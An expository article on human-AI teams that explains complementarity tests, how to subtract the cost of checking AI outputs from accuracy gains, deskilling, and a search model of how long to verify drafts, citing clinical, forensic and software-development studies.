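# Deskilling and burden shifting in human-AI teams: when the cost of checking AI outputs cancels the gain

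## Human-AI teams and what they are expected to gain

Researchers use the term "human-AI team" for a person who produces a decision or a piece of work with the help of an AI system and is responsible for the result. For example, a dermatologist examines a mole, photographs it and runs the image through a classifier, a program that sorts pictures of skin lesions into benign and malignant. The program classifies the mole as malignant, and the dermatologist looks again, weighs the patient's history and decides whether to cut it out.

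Hospitals, software firms and offices set up human-AI teams hoping to reduce errors. But these teams also create work for people, who have to check what the AI produces, watch for failures, think longer when its output conflicts with their own judgment, and relearn how it behaves after an update. People who rely on the system for long enough may also lose the skill they need to check it.

### The test of complementarity

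Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) use the dermatologist as a model case in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. The ground truth is what a skin lesion really is, which a clinic usually learns from a pathologist's report on the removed tissue. Error is the distance between a set of answers and the ground truth. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, it can be the share of misclassified lesions.

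Reliance, in the narrow sense that Ferrario and colleagues give it, means that the final answer is either the dermatologist's own or the classifier's. It is appropriate reliance if she takes the classifier's answer where it corrects her mistake and ignores it where it is wrong. Complementarity is a matter of results: over a set of cases, the team makes less error than the dermatologist alone and also less than the classifier alone. The standard test has two possible outcomes, yes and no. The answer is yes if

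E(team) < min{ E(person), E(AI) }

and no otherwise, where E is the average error over the same cases and min picks the smaller of the two values.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) illustrates the test with two tasks from one experiment. In classifying photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. The team passed the test because it did better than either alone, and its gross gain was the nine percentage points between its accuracy and that of people alone. In identifying fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the team 69%. The team failed this time because the AI alone did better, although a comparison with only unaided people would have counted the result as a success.

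Ferrario and colleagues present complementarity as a step beyond reliance, since exchanging information can lead to an answer that neither party first proposed. The standard test, which compares the team's average performance with that of each party alone, does not require a new answer. Suppose the dermatologist misjudges one of two moles and the classifier misjudges the other. If she picks the right answer both times, the team makes no errors while each party alone makes one, so the team passes. Ferrario (2026) proves in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that such picking can never pass a stricter test, which compares the team on each case with whichever party did better on that case. In yes-or-no classification, no method that keeps the team's probability between the person's and the AI's can pass it either. Ferrario recommends the stricter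 test where individual errors matter, as in diagnosis. It reveals missed opportunities that an average conceals, but it seems a poor guide to whether a clinic should adopt a classifier. A clinic can use the dermatologist alone or the classifier alone, which are the alternatives in the standard test, but it cannot know in advance which will do better on each mole.

Both tests require the correct diagnosis, which the clinic does not yet have when the dermatologist examines a mole. Ferrario and colleagues point out that if it did, it would have no use for the classifier. To compute the three error rates, somebody must gather cases with known answers and record for each one what the dermatologist thought unaided, what the classifier returned and what she finally decided. For Ferrario and colleagues, the role of a good record over past cases is to give a patient or a regulator some reason to accept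 the team's answers. The record does not show which of two conflicting answers is right in a new case.

The record can also become outdated when the vendor updates the software or the dermatologist changes how she uses it. A team can pass the test on average but fail it for one group of patients. Because the test is relative, two poor performers can pass by doing slightly better together than alone, even if their joint performance is still poor.

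### Where a gain can come from

A human-AI team can gain from working together because the human and the AI use different information and make mistakes on different cases. For example, a dermatologist may have heard from the patient that a mole changed over the summer and seen the patient's other moles, while the classifier was trained on more images than she will see in her career.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a model. It defines the value of a piece of information as the reduction in expected error that someone could get by using it perfectly. The AI's marginal value to a person is the value of both sources together minus the value of what the person already had: v(AI | person) = v(AI, person) − v(person). An excellent classifier adds little if it works from the same evidence as the dermatologist, and a mediocre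 one may add more if its evidence is different. The model then reduces the marginal value by a penalty for using the advice badly.

The penalty in the model comes from correlation neglect, the habit of treating advice as independent confirmation when it rests on evidence one has already counted. For example, a doctor might lean towards a diagnosis because of an abnormal blood result, then count that result again by treating an AI recommendation that already reflects it as new evidence. In the model, advice helps even a person with this habit as long as the two sources overlap little. At moderate overlap, a weak AI makes decisions worse than they would be without it. At high overlap, the best arrangement is always either the person alone or the AI alone. Whatever the overlap, a steadily improving AI eventually outperforms the team if people do not get better at using it. This theoretical result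 covers only one bias and does not predict when these changes will happen, but it shows that the gain from teaming depends on more than the error rates of the person and the AI.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) puts the same point in a more practical form. If the team always keeps an answer that the person and the AI share, its results can differ from theirs only where the two disagree. Campagner and colleagues prove that the team then beats both parties if and only if the AI is wrong more often than right when the person overrules it, and the person's own answer was wrong more often than right when the person gives way.

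They looked for this pattern in seven sets of clinical data and found a gain in three. In one of these, 21 endoscopists judged video clips of colorectal lesions with a real AI tool. Alone, the endoscopists were right 77% of the time and the AI 73%. With the AI, the endoscopists were right 80% of the time. They overruled it 1,205 times and were right in 954 of those cases. Radiologists who read knee scans with a simulated AI did worse than the AI alone. The radiologists were right 76% of the time alone and 77% with the AI's advice, while the AI alone was right 80% of the time. They overruled the AI 440 times, and it had been right in 238 of those cases.

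In all four sets without a gain, the AI alone was more accurate than the clinicians alone. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI makes people less ready to correct it. Their counts fit stubbornness better than the deference this explanation would predict. In each of the four sets, clinicians kept their first answer in most disagreements, and too often the AI had been right. The procedure may have encouraged this, because every clinician committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

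### How often teams achieve it

The best-known meta-analysis of human-AI teams, by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), pools 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in units of standard deviation. On average, the teams did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64). They fell short of complementarity because they did worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

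The average combines very different situations. About 85% of the effect sizes came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed list of options, and the average effect for these was −0.27. For creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, it was +0.19. The difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant, but the creation figure rests on only 34 effect sizes and its confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, so the evidence for a gain in creation tasks was promising but inconclusive in 2024. Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered even more. The team beat both when people alone outperformed the AI (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI's advice, which would explain the bird and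 hotel-review results. Researchers had put much effort into explaining the AI's answers and displaying its confidence, but neither made a significant difference.

Those experiments mostly predate generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative systems, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The results were similar, with teams performing better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.35). The second figure is less certain than the size of the collection suggests, because only 171 of the effect sizes come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, and people audited 30 papers at each step. Still, a loss of −0.20 remained when the researchers removed outlying experiments. Teams in which the person and the AI took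 separate parts of a task did better than the rest, although that comparison is exploratory and cannot establish a cause.

These results do not justify a hospital dismissing either its dermatologists or its classifier. They varied greatly between experiments, and where law or safety rules out letting the AI decide alone, the relevant comparison is between people working with the AI and people working without it. Neither synthesis compares the improvement with the effort people put in to get it, or covers a long enough period to show what happens to their skills.

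### The work of checking and the skill behind it

Verification means checking whether a particular AI output is correct and fit for use before acting on it. For the dermatologist, this may mean taking a second look through the dermatoscope, comparing the lesion with last year's photograph or asking a colleague. Epistemic burden is the wider work of establishing that an output deserves belief, including keeping track of which kinds of lesion the classifier tends to get wrong. Ferrario and colleagues warn that a design whose gains depend on sustained monitoring, longer deliberation or extensive retraining "may merely shift epistemic burden onto users".

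Burden shifting means moving the work of checking AI outputs, or the consequences of not checking them, onto someone else without a matching benefit to them. Suppose a clinic buys the classifier and shortens every appointment because of it. The dermatologist may check the outputs in her own time and carry the burden herself, or she may skip the checks and leave the burden to the patient whose melanoma is missed.

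This kind of checking takes skill, and three things can go wrong with that skill. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing the terms deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling together. Deskilling is the loss of a skill. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire it because the AI did the thinking that would have taught the trainee. Mis-skilling is learning the AI's errors, as when a clinician absorbs faulty advice and comes to reason the same way.

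Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling call for different evidence. Deskilling is measured as a fall in unaided performance, meaning how well a person does the task with the AI switched off. A trainee who never learned the skill has no earlier level to fall from, so researchers need a comparison group who trained without the AI. Experienced clinicians can have the same gap when they meet a disease whose typical course they never learned to recognise. Mis-skilling can happen at any stage of a career, and it undermines the gain from human-AI teams because that gain depends on the person and the AI making different mistakes. A dermatologist who has learned to make the classifier's mistakes has little ability to correct them.

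It is hard to say how common any of this is. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025), which calls never-skilling "upskilling inhibition", reviewed 22 articles on the subject and found limited conclusive evidence. The articles were interview studies, reviews, essays and opinion pieces, which can describe concerns and possible mechanisms but cannot measure a decline in skill. The best-known direct measurements come from colonoscopy.

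Ferrario and colleagues expect the burden on their dermatologist to shrink as her expertise grows. Natali and colleagues, by contrast, describe doctors who mostly validate AI recommendations gradually losing the judgement that validation needs. Both could be true of one person for a time, if she learns how the classifier behaves while forgetting how to read a mole without it. What do people have to do to obtain the gain, and is it still worth having after subtracting the effort this takes?

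## Subtracting the cost of interaction from the gain

To decide whether a gain in accuracy is worth the effort, a clinic has to weigh errors against minutes of work, which have no common unit. Ferrario and colleagues propose a way to do this. They begin with the gross gain, which is the error of the better single party minus the error of the team:

gross gain = min{ E(person), E(AI) } − E(team)

The gross gain is positive whenever the team passes the standard test of complementarity, and it also shows by how much the team passes. From it they subtract the cost of the collaboration:

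net gain = gross gain − λ × cost

The threshold rate λ converts cost into error. It is the smallest reduction in error that an institution requires for each unit of cost, such as a minute of a dermatologist's time. Complementarity is efficient if the net gain is positive, that is, if the gross gain per unit of cost is larger than λ.

Interaction cost is whatever a clinic spends to obtain and keep the gain. Ferrario and colleagues include monitoring, second opinions, audits, documentation, procedures for escalating difficult cases, and seeing fewer patients in a day. They also mention mental effort, longer decisions and extra training. A clinic can count the total in minutes, staff-hours or money, but mental effort does not convert easily into any of these. For example, a dermatologist may spend no more time on each case but still be more tired at the end of the day.

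In an invented example, the AI errs in 8 of 100 cases, the clinician in 10 and the team in 6. The gross gain is measured against the AI because it is more accurate than the clinician, so it is two fewer errors per 100 cases, or 0.02 per case. The clinic sets λ at 0.005 errors per minute, which means that it wants one fewer error for every 200 minutes of checking. Checking is therefore worthwhile up to 0.02 / 0.005 = 4 minutes per case. At 3 minutes, the net gain is 0.02 − 0.015 = 0.005 errors per case. At 5 minutes, it is 0.02 − 0.025 = −0.005. The team still makes fewer errors than the AI, but checking takes more time than the clinic considers the improvement worth.

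### Choosing the threshold rate

No experiment can determine λ, because it expresses an institution's priorities. Ferrario and colleagues suggest three ways to set it, the simplest of which is a house rule. For example, a hospital might add a minute of expert review only if that minute reduces error by at least a stated amount, which is then λ. This works if the hospital already has such a rule and some reason for the amount it chose.

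A hospital without a rule can borrow one from health economics. Health services decide how much they will pay for a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life weighted by how healthy it is. *Cost-effectiveness of out-of-hospital continuous positive airway pressure for acute respiratory failure*, a study of breathing support for emergency patients, gave £20,000 per QALY as the usual British threshold in 2021. Ferrario and colleagues suggest restating such a figure in the units of the task, for example as missed diagnoses avoided per staff-hour. Suppose that the average error loses a patient a tenth of a QALY, worth £2,000 at that threshold, and that a clinician's minute costs £2. Avoiding one error is then worth 1,000 minutes of checking, so λ is 0.001 and the break-even point in the invented example moves from 4 minutes per case to 20, even though the team and its error rates are the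 same.

The third way is structured consultation. The hospital asks experts, oversight bodies and the people affected by the decisions what trade-off they would accept, and records their reasons so that auditors can examine them later. Ferrario and colleagues recommend this for high-stakes uses in which the system's reliability depends partly on people accepting it.

Ferrario and colleagues expect λ, the weight they put on the cost of interaction, to be higher in hospitals than in training or low-stakes settings, because hospitals treat interaction as expensive. Health economists normally use λ for the inverse, the money they would pay per unit of health. *A cost-utility analysis comparing endovascular coiling to neurosurgical clipping*, for example, calculates a net benefit in QALYs by dividing the extra cost by this payment threshold and subtracting the result from the QALYs gained. Ferrario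 and colleagues multiply by λ where that study divides by the threshold, so their λ falls as the value of avoiding an error rises. Hospitals often have both scarce clinicians, which raise λ, and grave errors, which lower it, and which effect is larger will depend on the ward.

Clinicians may find it hard to say how many errors per minute they would accept. Decision curve analysis, an established method for judging diagnostic tests and prediction models, uses an easier question for a similar purpose. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) explain in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* that researchers can ask clinicians how many patients they would put through a perfect test to find one true case. They call the reciprocal of that number the "test harm" and subtract it from the test's benefit. A dermatologist could similarly say how many outputs she would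 check, at 4 minutes each, to prevent one error. If she says 50, each check has to prevent at least 0.02 errors, which gives a λ of 0.005 per minute.

If people can't agree on a value, the clinic can show how the result depends on it. *Observational Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Using Routine Data* took this approach to hospital care for chronic lung disease. The British health service had no agreed threshold for survival at 90 days, so the study repeated its calculation at five values between £5,000 and £50,000. In the invented example, checking for 3 minutes per case yields a positive net gain at any λ below about 0.0067. A clinic could publish that figure and let readers compare it with their own threshold.

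### Complementarity as evidence of reliability

Ferrario and colleagues do not want institutions to pursue complementarity for its own sake. Their reasons come from computational reliabilism, a theory of when someone is justified in believing a computer's output. Durán and Formanek's *Grounds for trust* (2019) developed the theory for computer simulations, building on Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. In Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025), the justification rests on "reliability indicators", such as test results, expert competence and sound research practice, and does not require anyone to see inside the algorithm. Ferrario and colleagues apply the theory to the dermatologist and her classifier as a single process. A record of complementarity is then one indicator among several, because it suggests that the process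 would have been less reliable if either had worked alone. But a team can be reliable without complementarity. A dermatologist who always followed a classifier that never erred would always be right, though the team could not outperform the classifier. Complementarity does not guarantee reliability either, since two poor performers can do better together than either does alone while remaining unreliable. Ferrario and colleagues therefore advise regulators against making complementarity compulsory, which would encourage institutions to pursue a relative score. They also give little weight to a small gain that takes great effort to sustain.

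Their reporting checklist follows from this view. Only two of its 14 items are devoted to complementarity. On performance, an institution reports the error of the person, the AI and the team, the gross and net gains and their stability over time, and the results for different groups of patients. On cost, it reports what it counted, in which unit, and how it estimated the total. It also states λ, how it arrived at the value and how often it will review it. The remaining items describe the conditions under which the figures hold. They cover which cases the AI is meant for, how the team resolves disagreements, who may use the system and with what training, and when uncertainty triggers human review. They also cover why the target and the data suit the decision, which standard of fairness applies and who audits it, and how the institution handles updates, incidents and responsibility. The cost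 should include the staff time spent completing the checklist.

### A gain that a laboratory should not pursue

Ferrario and colleagues illustrate inefficient complementarity with a forensic laboratory that compares short, noisy recordings of robbery calls with interviews of suspects. The laboratory uses a speaker-recognition program that returns a likelihood ratio, a number expressing how much better the recording fits the hypothesis that the suspect is the caller than the hypothesis that someone else is. The program is reliable only under the conditions in which it has passed validation, which limit the length of the recording, the language and any disguise of the voice. Clarice, a certified examiner, checks the quality of each recording, looks for distortions and documents her assessment for the court.

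Clarice and the program are both accurate and usually agree, so together they are only slightly more accurate than the better of the two alone. Each further round of comparison takes her time, and she has to document it well enough to withstand cross-examination. Meanwhile, investigations stall, courts postpone hearings and the backlog grows. The laboratory accepts a gain when it takes little extra work but does not organise its work around getting one. It relies instead on peer review, proficiency tests, control over software versions and rules about when the program must not give an answer.

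The example contains no figures for the gain, the cost or λ, so it illustrates the argument without testing it. It does show that a delay can burden people outside the laboratory, including a suspect waiting for a hearing, and that counting only Clarice's hours would leave out that burden.

### Putting errors and minutes on the same footing

The formula works only if error and cost are both averages per case or both totals. Ferrario and colleagues total the cost over all cases, but common measures of error, such as the mean squared error they use as an example, are averages. At 3 minutes per case, the invented clinic spends 300 minutes on its 100 cases. Subtracting 0.005 × 300 from the average gain of 0.02 gives −1.48, which wrongly suggests a net loss from the collaboration. With totals throughout, the net gain is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 errors per 100 cases, or 0.005 per case.

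Time spent only once, such as on training, needs careful treatment because its effect on the net gain depends on the number of cases. If a clinician takes a two-hour course on the AI, the course adds 1.2 minutes per case over 100 cases, which makes the net gain slightly negative. Over 1,000 cases, it adds only 0.12 minutes per case, and the net gain stays positive. The clinic therefore has to estimate how many cases it will handle before the course goes out of date.

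Errors of different kinds may also need different weights. Suppose that the AI's 8 errors are seven unnecessary biopsies and one missed cancer, while the team's 6 errors are three of each. Vickers and colleagues describe a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. That doctor treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. With that weighting, the AI's errors add up to 16 and the team's to 30, so there is no gain to subtract from. The formula works with any measure of error, including a weighted one, so the clinic can avoid mistaking a loss for a gain by choosing the weights before it counts the errors.

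A set of 100 cases is also far too small to establish a gain of two errors. If the AI and the team each handled a separate set of 100 cases, the 95% margin of error around the difference would be plus or minus about seven errors. Vickers and colleagues point out that classical decision theory favours the option with the best expected result even when the difference is not statistically significant. That is reasonable when neither option requires extra resources, but a clinic about to commit its staff to years of checking has good reason to collect more cases first.

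### What the team is an alternative to

The formula does not define the baseline for the team's cost, which could be zero or the cost of the better party working alone. Suppose the clinician spends 5 minutes examining each patient with or without the AI, plus 3 minutes checking the AI's output when using it. The net gain of 0.005 then compares the team's errors with those of the AI alone, but the team's minutes with those of the clinician alone, so it does not measure what the clinic would gain by choosing the team over either one.

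Health economists avoid this by measuring both from the same starting point. In *A Computationally Efficient Method for Probabilistic Parameter Threshold Analysis*, the incremental net benefit of a treatment depends on its extra effect and its extra cost, both relative to one baseline. A clinic can do the same by adding λ × minutes to the error of every option and choosing the lowest total:

| Option (invented figures) | Errors per case | Clinician's minutes per case | Errors + 0.005 × minutes |
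|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 0.10 | 5 | 0.125 |
| AI alone | 0.08 | 0 | 0.080 |
| Clinician with AI | 0.06 | 8 | 0.100 |

The AI alone now comes out best because it uses none of the clinician's time. If the law requires a clinician to decide, the hospital can't use the AI alone, but the team still beats the clinician alone by 0.025. Campagner and colleagues call an improvement on the unaided person "human augmentation", and a hospital in this position would subtract the cost from that gain. The measured gain will grow if clinicians get worse at working unaided, even if the team gets no better.

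The clinic could also send some cases to the AI alone and others to the clinician alone. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found experimentally that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and also showed the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues model. Unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, the best design in that study assigns most cases to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help.

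The method in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) makes this choice case by case. It counts a cost, already expressed in units of error, only when the system asks a person for input. It also chooses how to present the AI's output, because the presentation affects the person's answer. In tests on data that included records of radiologists working with an AI, the method adapted to different costs of human input without retraining and did about as well as the comparison methods, or better. With this approach, a clinic can check only the cases in which the benefit is likely to exceed the cost, instead of deciding whether checking is worthwhile on average.

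### Teams that save time

Net gain is undefined when the gross gain is zero, so the formula cannot be applied to a team that works faster but is no more accurate. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) cites two trials of such teams in breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, single reading with AI support performed as well as standard double reading and reduced the screen-reading workload by 44%. In a British trial, replacing the second reader with an AI gave equivalent performance with 46% less human reading.

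Measuring both errors and minutes against current practice solves the problem. If the hypothetical clinician kept her error rate of 0.10 but needed only 3 minutes with the AI instead of 5, her total would fall from 0.125 to 0.115. The two minutes saved would count as a gain of 0.01 at the clinic's λ.

The ratio of gain to cost, which Ferrario and colleagues also ask institutions to report, cannot be interpreted in such cases. It is negative both for a team that makes fewer errors in less time and for one that makes more errors in more time. *A Computationally Efficient Method for Probabilistic Parameter Threshold Analysis* similarly warns that cost-effectiveness ratios are interpretable only when the extra effects and the extra costs are all positive. The gain minus the converted cost avoids this problem, so it is the better figure to publish.

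### What an average hides

A clinic can have a positive net gain and still be doing the wrong amount of checking. Suppose that the first minute of checking reduces the errors from 8 to 6.5 per 100 cases, and that two more minutes reduce them to 6. The net gain is 0.01 after one minute but only 0.005 after three, so the last two minutes lower it. Diminishing returns of this kind are a standard assumption in models of checking, since obvious errors take little effort to find. The house rule that Ferrario and colleagues suggest would stop the clinician at the right point, because it applies λ to each additional minute. Their test of efficiency would approve all three minutes, since it applies λ to the total time.

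An average over several clinicians can be even more misleading. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), which studied people who made stocking decisions with the help of a language model, separates complementarity in a population from complementarity in an individual. In an invented example, one clinician makes 4 errors per 100 cases with or without the AI, while another makes 16 alone and 8 with it. They average 10 errors alone and 6 with the AI, and the AI alone makes 8, as before. But neither clinician makes fewer errors with the AI than the better of the two, clinician or AI, would make alone. The strong clinician ignores the AI and the weak one copies it, so the clinic would get the same average of 6 errors without any checking if the AI took over the weak clinician's cases. Calculating the gain for each clinician would show this, provided that the clinic has enough cases from each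 of them.

A single λ also leaves out the difference between how workers and their institution weigh effort. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how carefully to check the result. The worker counts all of the effort involved, while the institution counts only a fraction of it, ξ, and has its own stake in success and failure. Each side's λ is its weight on effort divided by how much more it gains from a success than from a failure. With the paper's illustrative values, λ is about 0.012 for the institution and 0.071 for the worker, about six times as high. These values are assumptions, not measurements, but some gap is likely wherever staff check outputs in their own time or get little credit for the errors they catch.

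The clinic can partly fix this by calculating the net gain separately for the clinician, the institution and the patient, each with its own costs and its own λ. The results may conflict, and the formula doesn't determine whose should take priority. But the clinic could at least see when its plans depend on effort that its staff have no reason to make. If the invented clinician's λ were six times the clinic's 0.005, checking would be worthwhile for her for at most 40 seconds per case, while the clinic's calculation allows 4 minutes.

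## Checking a finished AI output

In much of the work people share with AI systems, the AI produces a complete draft and a person decides whether to use it. A programmer receives code, an analyst receives a report, and a doctor receives a note of a consultation or a reply to a patient's message. Getting the draft takes little time, so most of the interaction cost is the time spent checking and correcting it. Whether the net gain is positive depends on that time and on the number of escaped errors, meaning errors that pass the check and reach whoever uses the result.

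### The steps of a check

Suppose an AI system listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record. The doctor reads the draft. She then needs evidence from outside the draft, such as her memory of the consultation, a recording or the patient's list of medicines. She compares the draft with this evidence, then repairs what is wrong or, if too much is wrong, throws the draft away and writes the note herself.

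The search for evidence is the easiest step to skip, because the finished note looks the same whether or not the doctor does it. A note with the wrong dose can read as smoothly as one with the right dose. Reading the note alone is even less useful for catching omissions. If the draft leaves out an allergy the patient mentioned, everything in it can still be accurate, so the doctor will notice the omission only if she starts from what the patient said and looks for it in the note.

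The evidence needed to check an AI output is much easier to get in some kinds of work than in others. A programmer may be able to run a set of tests in seconds, while an analyst has to open the documents behind each figure. A doctor who checks a note straight after the consultation can rely on her memory, but by the evening she may need the recording. To check a drafted reply to a patient, she may have to open the patient's record, which can be most of the work of answering the message herself.

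In *Human Oversight and Overload*, Gəruslu (2026) counts fitting the AI's output into the rest of the system as a further step for software. He also argues that the work of checking grows faster than the size of the request. A programmer can quickly check a test for a single function, but for a complete shopping-cart system she has to review many files and the connections between them. The argument is plausible, but it rests on eight sources, seven of them blogs and similar writing by practitioners, and includes no measurements.

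### How long a check should take

A doctor could always check a little longer, so she needs some way of deciding when to stop. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, an independent preprint, borrows one from search theory, which B. O. Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. Someone who looks steadily for a hidden object, with no idea where it is, finds it within V minutes with probability

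chance of finding it = 1 − exp(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an object that is there. Lijo treats an error in a draft as the hidden object. If κ is 5 minutes, a check of 5 minutes finds 63% of the errors, 10 minutes finds 86% and 15 minutes finds 95%. Each extra minute finds less than the one before.

Three more quantities determine how long to keep checking. The AI's error rate, q, is the share of drafts that contain an error. Repairing an error found in time takes R minutes, and a missed error uses up c minutes later, often someone else's. Finding an error therefore saves c − R minutes. In Lijo's example, R is 10 minutes and c is 600, so each error found saves 590 minutes.

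If 10% of drafts contain an error, checking at first saves 0.10 × 590 / 5 = 11.8 minutes for every minute it takes. This return shrinks as the check goes on. The best moment to stop is when another minute of checking saves only one minute, which happens after about 12 minutes. In general,

best checking time = κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

and q† is the error rate below which checking does not pay at all. In the example it is 5/590, or about 0.85%. At an error rate of 1%, just above that level, the best checking time is only 50 seconds.

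Setting c plays the same role as setting the threshold rate λ in Ferrario and colleagues' formula. If an escaped error counts as 600 minutes, λ is 1/600, or about 0.0017 errors per minute. A clinic that sets λ at 0.005 counts an escaped error as only 200 minutes, which raises q† to about 2.6%.

In the model, a person who knows the AI's error rate and checks for the best length of time leaves errors in 0.85% of drafts, whether the AI errs in 30% of drafts or in 2%. As the AI improves, she spends less time checking, which exactly cancels the gain in accuracy. The work gets faster but no more accurate until the AI's error rate falls below 0.85%, when she stops checking.

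She also needs grounds to stop checking. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.85%, someone has to audit 352 drafts of that kind of work and find no errors. This audit is also an interaction cost. Lijo's rule applies only to the kind of task that the auditors sampled.

### Why over-trust looks fast

Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-drafted page of financial figures, a task that takes 90 minutes by hand. One compares the draft with the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in 6 minutes. Timing only the analysts' work makes the careless one appear to save more time, because it leaves out the time someone else will later spend on the two wrong figures.

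The search model estimates the size of this effect. Suppose that the AI errs in 10% of drafts but the person checking them believes that it errs in 1%. She checks each draft for 50 seconds instead of 12 minutes and makes fewer repairs, so she appears to save about 12 minutes per draft. But errors now escape in 8.5% of drafts instead of 0.85%. At 600 minutes each, the extra errors add about 46 minutes per draft, which turns the apparent saving into a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

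Overestimating the error rate by a factor of ten would do much less harm than underestimating it by the same factor, because she would waste only about 7 minutes per draft. This favours caution with an unfamiliar AI system, at least where missed errors have serious consequences.

An institution may not know how much time it loses to each escaped error. Lijo suggests calculating the break-even time per error by dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra escaped errors per task. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more errors per 100 tasks, it saves time overall only if an error takes less than 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes to deal with.

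He applies this to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them reached the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right. Using GPT-4 would have saved time overall only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, but the published results also fit the explanation that they thought an experimental task did not deserve a careful check.

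The exact numbers depend on assuming that a draft contains at most one error that matters, that repairs always work, and that there are no false alarms. The model also assumes that the person decides in advance how long to check, and that she weighs the consequences of escaped errors even when they fall on somebody else. The exponential curve holds only if she searches as well for rare errors as for common ones, which may not be true over a long run of mostly correct drafts. When Lijo tried other search curves, the formula for the best checking time failed and the share of escaped errors was no longer constant. Over-trust still never made the work slower or better, and in 11 of 12 comparisons it made the work both faster and worse. This is the model's most robust result, because it requires only that people check less when they expect fewer errors.

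Lijo tested the model on AI reviewers, not on people. A Claude reviewer checked drafts containing nine financial figures and could look up each one. Lijo told it to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes, so looking up all nine was worthwhile whenever more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. When he told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but it almost always looked up either every figure or none, whereas the model predicts a gradual increase. When he told it that 3% of drafts contained an error but 30% did, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews. It missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of the drafts, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment supports the claim about over-trust for a reviewer that follows written time values, but people have no such values in front of them.

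### What developers gained and lost

Software has the most detailed measurements of how checking affects professionals. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The tasks took about two hours each on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developers could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used a code editor with a built-in assistant and the Claude models of early 2025.

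The tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the assistant's suggestions. Three quarters reported reading every line of AI-generated code, and 56% often had to make major changes to it.

In screen recordings of 44 tasks done with AI, the developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Assuming that share held for the whole experiment, they would still have been roughly 8% slower with AI if the reviewing and cleanup had taken no time. Some of the remaining slowdown probably came from writing prompts, waiting for answers and abandoning failed attempts. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before he deleted the result and wrote the code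 himself.

The developers' familiarity with the projects probably contributed to the slowdown. They had knowledge of the code that the AI lacked, and they lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code.

The figure also depends on the averaging method. Lijo reanalysed the data and found that total hours rose by 24%, but a stricter method for such a small group gave an interval that just included zero. No developer did the same task both with and without AI, so the share of tasks on which AI helped could be anywhere from 3% to 82%. After colleagues reviewed the code, developers spent 14.9 minutes per task on corrections when they could use AI and 9.7 minutes when they could not. This would be consistent with more escaped errors, but the difference is not statistically significant.

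The tools have improved a great deal since then. From August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first experiment took 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). Newly recruited developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these results unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. These problems probably hide some of the time AI saves, and METR believes developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, although it cannot say how much more.

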